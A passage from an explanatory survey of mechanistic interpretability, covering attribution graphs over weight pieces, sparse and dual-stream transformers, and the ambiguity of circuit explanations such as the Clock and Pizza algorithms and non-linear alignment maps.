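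$$\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'} .$$

The star means the derivative excludes routes through other pieces, so it measures only the direct effect. They also search for the pieces needed for a single prediction, using the same combination of random and adversarial masks.

One prompt begins "< u , v", and the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The graph for this prediction has 158 pieces, which suggest the following steps.

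1. In layer 1, the position of "v" attends to the opening bracket. The general preference for recent tokens (pieces 316 and 329) is partly responsible, as is key piece 119, which responds to punctuation and brackets.
2. Eight value pieces read the opening bracket. Some respond to many kinds of delimiter and others mainly to opening angle brackets. One of the five output pieces at "v" is active mostly when an angle bracket is still open.
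3. In layer 2, query pieces at "v" read information that layer 1 wrote there, and match key pieces that respond to opening delimiters. This is query composition between weight pieces instead of whole heads.
4. Layer 2 copies more information about the type of bracket to "v".
5. Pieces in the MLP layers of layers 2 and 3 read this information and raise the logit of the closing angle bracket.

Ablations in the original model support the main steps. Removing the attention output pieces of layer 1 at "v" lowers the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing those of layer 2 lowers it to 0.02 but raises the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies the correct kind. Removing the most influential MLP piece in layer 2 lowers the correct bracket's probability to 0.243, removing the one in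 layer 3 lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

Nothing in the attention mechanism depends on the comma, so by this account the model should also be able to close the bracket right after "u". The closing bracket is its most likely prediction there, although with a probability of only 0.119.

Much of the graph remains unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues could not work out what one of the five output pieces in layer 1 responds to, and they interpreted many others from lists of examples and automatically generated labels. The derivatives are valid only near the activations on this prompt, and they can underestimate effects that pass through a head whose attention is almost entirely on one token. The graph also can't be run as a program, because it records how strongly pieces influence one another but not the functions that connect them.

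### When a small circuit is too small

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for circuits without adversarial masks, by removing every piece outside the circuit. For the closing bracket, this produced a much smaller graph of 14 pieces. The graph predicts the bracket correctly when all other pieces are removed, but fails completely when an optimiser can restore some of them.

The contrast is clearest for the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough to raise that probability to 0.895. They form two easily described pathways. One carries gender information from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb and favours a pronoun. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

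When the optimiser can choose which of the other pieces to restore, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. Some of the restored pieces promote other words, and the six pieces cannot suppress them. A graph found with adversarial masks needs 150 pieces, and the optimiser still reduces the probability to 0.443.

A circuit that performs better than the complete model has probably lost something, such as the evidence for alternative predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by removing everything else. Their graphs are a demanding alternative, but a circuit of 150 pieces for one pronoun is much harder for a person to understand.

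### Changing only what a piece writes

If a piece has separate read and write vectors, changing the write vector should change what the piece writes but not when it acts. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in an MLP layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon with the letter "o", as in a surprised face. They replaced the write vector $U_c$ with $-\alpha\, \hat u_o$, where $\hat u_o$ is the unembedding direction of "o", scaled to length 1. The piece's reading is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign is needed to raise the logit of "o".

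The edit worked, though larger values of $\alpha$ caused more side effects as they made "o" more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that trains a small, low-rank change to the same matrix. With 947 training examples, this method had a better trade-off than the manual edit near emoticons and in other text. With only ten, its trade-off was better near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that the piece's read vector detects emoticons, but not that editing pieces by hand is the best way to change a model. The researchers also chose this example because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons.

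### Training models with fewer connections

One can also train a model to be less tangled from the start. Barez and colleagues classify training with sparse weights as one way to make models interpretable by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. An ordinary transformer's coordinates can be rotated without losing anything, but rotating a sparse model's coordinates would make most of these zero weights nonzero, so its individual coordinates can be meaningful.

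One of their circuits closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works as follows.

1. The embedding writes the opening mark into the stream.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron writes to a coordinate that is positive for either kind of quotation mark. Another writes to a coordinate that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head's key reads the first coordinate and its value reads the second. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
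4. The unembedding converts the sign of the copied value into a higher logit for the matching mark.

For example, if the second coordinate is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, a head that gives the opening mark a weight of 0.94 copies 0.94 or −0.94. Each step involves few enough numbers to follow by hand, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model.

For a model of a given size, sparser weights make circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model also doesn't necessarily explain an existing one, since the two may solve a task differently. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained maps, called bridges, between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one. A change to an interpretable part of the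 sparse model can then have a corresponding effect on the ordinary model. They describe these results as preliminary.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, restrict where modules can write instead of how many weights they have. Their model splits the residual stream in two. Attention layers write to a token stream, which starts as the token embeddings, and MLP layers write to a context stream, which starts at zero. Queries, keys and MLP layers read the sum of both streams, but values read only the token stream. An MLP layer can therefore influence where a later head attends, but its output can't directly enter that head's values.

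They also restrict how the value and output matrices can mix the parts of the stream assigned to different heads. With six heads and a stream of 516 dimensions, an ordinary matrix has 266,256 weights. Their preferred alternative has 36, one for each pair of heads, and these form a small table of how strongly each part contributes to each other part.

| Mixing between heads | Validation loss | Increase |
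|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One number per pair of heads, in attention only | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLP layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The increases understate the full effect on the loss, because even the unrestricted model in this comparison has two streams. In a separate experiment with a larger vocabulary and less training, dividing the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3%. All of these models are small, and Kerce and Fox trained them on school materials, so the effect on a general language model could differ.

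To test whether the two streams have distinct functions, Kerce and Fox removed each from a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. This difference is not surprising, because the token stream contains the original embeddings, which are the most direct record of the input. The difference also doesn't show that attention and MLP layers perform separate kinds of computation.

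A stricter and more informative version of the model keeps the token stream fixed at the original embeddings, so heads can copy information only about the tokens themselves, not the results of earlier heads or MLP layers. This rules out value composition, but later heads can still use earlier results in their queries and keys. The loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67 for the less restricted version. For these small models, at least, copying intermediate results between positions seems to add little once the stream is divided.

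## Could a different circuit explain the same behaviour equally well?

Two circuits proposed for the same trained network can pass the same tests but include different modules, or include the same modules but assign them different functions. Separate training runs can also produce different algorithms for the same task, so a circuit that correctly describes one model may be wrong for another that gives identical answers. A test that resolves one of these ambiguities may not help resolve the others.

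### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

A small example shows how both the modules and their functions can be ambiguous. Suppose a network computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits $a$ and $b$. Its three hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. The output is $(2 + h_1 - 4h_2 - 2h_3)/3$, and the answer is 1 if the output exceeds 0.5.

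| Bits equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output | Output without $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |

The answers stay correct without $h_1$, so a circuit of three neurons and a circuit of two are both sufficient. The function of $h_1$ is also ambiguous. It means "at least one bit is 1" if any value above 0 counts as true, but "both bits are 1" if only values above 1 count. Either label for $h_1$, combined with the labels of the other two neurons, determines the right answer.

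Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted alternative circuits in trained multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every subgraph as a stand-alone network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then counted the ways to label the neurons in each of these subgraphs as logic gates consistent with their activations. The subgraphs had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, for a total of 45,543 labelled circuits.

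They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. An assignment of values to neurons counted as a match only if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches in total, including matches for both algorithms.

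When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. The search accepted any subgraph that gave the right answers, so it counted a circuit and the same circuit with an extra connection that doesn't change the answers as two. The finding that two different algorithms both succeeded in one network is harder to dismiss.

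It is unclear how far the result extends to transformers. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer valid explanations, which suggests that ambiguity shrinks when tasks compete for the same neurons. But the decline stopped being significant beyond four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

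### Two algorithms for modular addition

The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition has a rival that starts from the same circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the rotation algorithm the Clock and its rival the Pizza. The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying their coordinates. If the two numbers have angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average is

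$$\cos\left(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right).$$

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line an average is on. To add 8 and 6 on a clock with 12 marks, it averages the points at 240 and 180 degrees. The result, $(-0.75, -0.43)$, lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2.

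For frequency $w$, the two algorithms produce the following logits for a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is a weakness because it is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-mark clock, the average for 2 and 8 falls at the centre, as does the average for 3 and 9, although the sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

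Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm, and one with attention weights fixed at a constant learned the Pizza algorithm. Both had circles in their embeddings, so one could not tell from the embeddings alone which algorithm a network used.

Other measurements could distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms. The Pizza algorithm depends on the two embeddings only through their average, so a small change to either should affect a logit in the same way. The average cosine similarity between these two effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the other network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula only 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8%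 with one circle and 91.4% with three, as one would expect if the circles compensate for one another.

A network's width and attention strength influenced which of the two algorithms it learned, with sharp transitions between them. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In one Pizza network, neurons with a frequency of 15 that respond strongly to a number $a$ also respond strongly to $a \pm 4$, because their response repeats every $59/15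 \approx 3.9$ numbers. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining groups with different spacings singles out one number. This description covers both algorithms but omits how the network multiplies or averages.

Additional training can also change which connections matter in a large model. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with versions that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked tokens in any order. For each pair, they used 500 prompts that both models answered correctly and listed the 1,000 connections estimated to be most important in each model.

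For Qwen2.5-7B and its retrained version, Dream, the two lists of important connections shared about 324 entries on the IOI task. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, they shared only about 16, and the average depth of the connections moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8. Kong and colleagues stress that these lists are not complete circuits. If many sets of connections are each sufficient for the behaviour, the lists could differ even though the models work in much the same way. The shift in depth is better evidence of a real change, because it persisted when the researchers resampled the prompts and varied the number of connections.

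### When any network matches any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually rotates an activation, swaps some coordinates between inputs and rotates back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, a perfect match between a network and an algorithm always exists if any invertible function $\varphi$ can replace the rotation.

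- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

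These assumptions are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding error. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs. The proof considers only swaps between values that inputs can produce, which is how researchers normally use DAS.

The result holds roughly because an unrestricted $\varphi$ can act as a lookup table. Suppose the proposed algorithm for IOI has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Each sentence produces a different activation, so $\varphi$ can identify the sentence and set one coordinate to the correct value of the variable. Swapping this coordinate creates a combination that no sentence produces, so $\varphi^{-1}$ can map it to any activation that makes the network output the other name. The third assumption guarantees that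 such an activation exists. The network then passes the test even though $\varphi$ has done the computation that the test was meant to detect in the network.

A match that exists may still be hard to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks to serve as $\varphi$. They first tested small perceptrons that decide whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Agreement with the two algorithms based on comparing pairs fell sharply in the third layer when the maps were linear, but was close to perfect in every layer when they were non-linear. The apparent location of the computation therefore depended on the kind of map. Agreement exceeded 80% with a non-linear map even when the perceptron had random weights. For a third algorithm, which only stores the first object, agreement stayed near 50% with every map.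 Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI. An eight-layer map agreed nearly perfectly with the largest model at every stage of training, even at the start, when the model's weights were random. The model learned the task only after about 3,000 steps, so the experiment goes further than the theorem, which doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. However, agreement was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences, so the map had evidently learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule.

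Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, they approached perfect agreement only near the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify taking this as support for linear representations, though they find the inference tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may supply part of the solution.

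The transformer architecture provides a better reason to consider only linear subspaces. Modules read the residual stream by matrix multiplication, so linear subspaces are the right candidates for studying what the next module reads. But this restriction could miss other information the model represents, since an MLP layer can use many neurons to decode information non-linearly.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention small recurrent networks that use a nonlinear code, storing a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. They know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model.

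### Other prompts, contrasts and search methods

Researchers can also find different circuits in one model because they ask slightly different questions. In their study of sequences, Lan and colleagues replaced "1 2 3" with "8 1 4" to obtain the altered activations. As in the experiment on numbers before a hyphen, this contrast would tend to leave out heads that only detect that a number is present.

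*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that changing the altered prompts can change which components a search recovers, that a circuit found with one template doesn't always carry over to paraphrases, and that different contrasts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. The paper proposes a method that ranks modules without altered prompts.

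1. For each of 100 examples of a task, they write five paraphrases and compute the gradient of the task's loss, which shows how small changes to the weights would affect performance. They average the gradients over the paraphrases.
2. For the attention heads or the MLP matrices of each layer, they apply a singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients and keep the directions that account for 95% of the total.
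3. They score each module by multiplying two numbers. One measures how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across examples, and the other measures the module's share of the retained directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

On GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as edge attribution patching, a standard technique that uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. For IOI, its ten top-ranked heads all belong to the published 26-head circuit, as do the top ten from one version of attribution patching. This agreement is good evidence that these heads matter, because the two methods use different information.

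This is weaker evidence that the method no longer depends on prompts. The loss can still contrast a right answer with a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues evaluate the rankings by patching with altered prompts. These comparisons also don't measure how much a ranking changes between sets of paraphrases. For attention heads, the method uses only the gradients of the value and output matrices, so it doesn't directly examine what determines where a head attends.

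### Components that recur across tasks

Finding the same heads with the same function in different tasks is evidence that circuits are not mostly artefacts of the prompts. Lan and colleagues found four heads in GPT-2 small that matter for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. The table shows how much performance fell when they removed each head from the circuit.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
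|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

They also checked what some of the heads respond to. In a prompt with the months in order and the numerals scrambled, head 4.4 attended from one month to another but not between numerals. Head 1.5 attended between members of the same type in any order. A head could matter for all three tasks for different reasons, so these attention tests make a shared function more plausible than the overlap in the table alone does. They report a similar shared circuit in Llama-2-7B.

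Some of these heads also appear in other studies. Head 0.1 is a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit. Zhang and colleagues include it among nine heads in the first three layers that matter for most of their 12 tasks. Restoring the part of the residual stream associated with these nine heads raised the logit difference on every task. Head 9.1 is one of the two main heads they found for comparing numbers.

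Reuse is harder to establish for more specialised heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2023 that the IOI circuit shares components with a circuit for naming an object's colour. According to Lan and colleagues, Merullo's team improved the model's answers about colours by making the inhibition heads suppress the wrong colours. However, Zhang and colleagues classify several inhibition heads and name-movers as specific to IOI, and restoring the subspace of their IOI-specific group lowered the logit difference for colours by 0.53. The two results may be compatible, because a head that helps with a task only after an intervention may be able to do the computation but not normally do it for that task.

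Labels such as "task-specific" also depend on which tasks and tests a study includes. Head 10.7 is the other main head that Zhang and colleagues identify for comparing numbers, but McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses copying on all kinds of text. Head 8.3 belongs to the group specific to IOI, but deleting the head's most strongly connected part hardly changed the inhibition signal in *Talking Heads*. That deletion left the rest of the head intact, so the result doesn't rule out some other role for the head.

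### How to choose between explanations

Restricting the alignment map is the most direct response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which requires maps far more flexible than a rotation, but it does not address the other ambiguities. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of unrotated neurons, so several explanations would have remained even if changing coordinates were forbidden. The misleading MLP direction in the IOI experiments was also linear, so allowing only linear maps would not have ruled it out.

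Comparing proposed functions with the weights can rule some of them out. In the XOR example, increasing $h_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by the same amount as increasing it from 1 to 2. The neuron therefore counts the bits that are 1, and neither logical label describes it well. The weights also rule out a lookup table, because no matrices in the model compute one. They help less in deciding which modules belong in a circuit. Removing $h_1$ keeps the answers correct but changes the output from 1 to 0.67 when one bit is 1, and someone has to decide whether that change matters.

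Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which an explanation must account for all the model's internal states and justify every omission by its causal effect. The adversarial tests of weight pieces follow a similar principle, but they produce much larger circuits.

Testing on new inputs is an effective way to catch explanations that memorise. The non-linear map for IOI, for example, failed on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues consider prediction central to a good explanation. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces with a general algorithm, the same algorithm should work for arrows. But researchers can't use new inputs to tell the Clock from the Pizza by their answers, because both algorithms are meant to give the right sum for all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers modulo 59. They have to compare logits or internal values instead.

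Geiger and colleagues also see merit in short descriptions, since there is evidence that networks tend to learn compressible solutions and that these generalise. A preference for brevity counts against complicated lookup tables, but Méloux and colleagues object that one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Two explanations can also be equally short. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and each takes three two-input gates, not counting negations. When a shorter description is less accurate than a longer one, neither paper offers a rule for trading length against accuracy.

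Another option is to accept more than one explanation. Geiger and colleagues would say that a network implements any algorithm that some map, however complex, aligns with it, but that not all of these algorithms explain the network well. Their example is the task of comparing two pairs of objects. Suppose a circuit computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Combining these two values shows whether the second pair matches, so a change of coordinates makes the circuit implement an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Yet no part of the circuit compares the second pair on its own, and imitating a change to the first comparison would also require rewriting how the circuit computes the final answer.

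Several explanations can also be true at different levels, as with the Pizza algorithm and the more abstract description based on remainders. This doesn't resolve a disagreement between two explanations at the same level about what a particular neuron contributes. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need to resolve it. Two circuits that predict the same answers would be equally useful for prediction, but they could imply that different modules should be edited.
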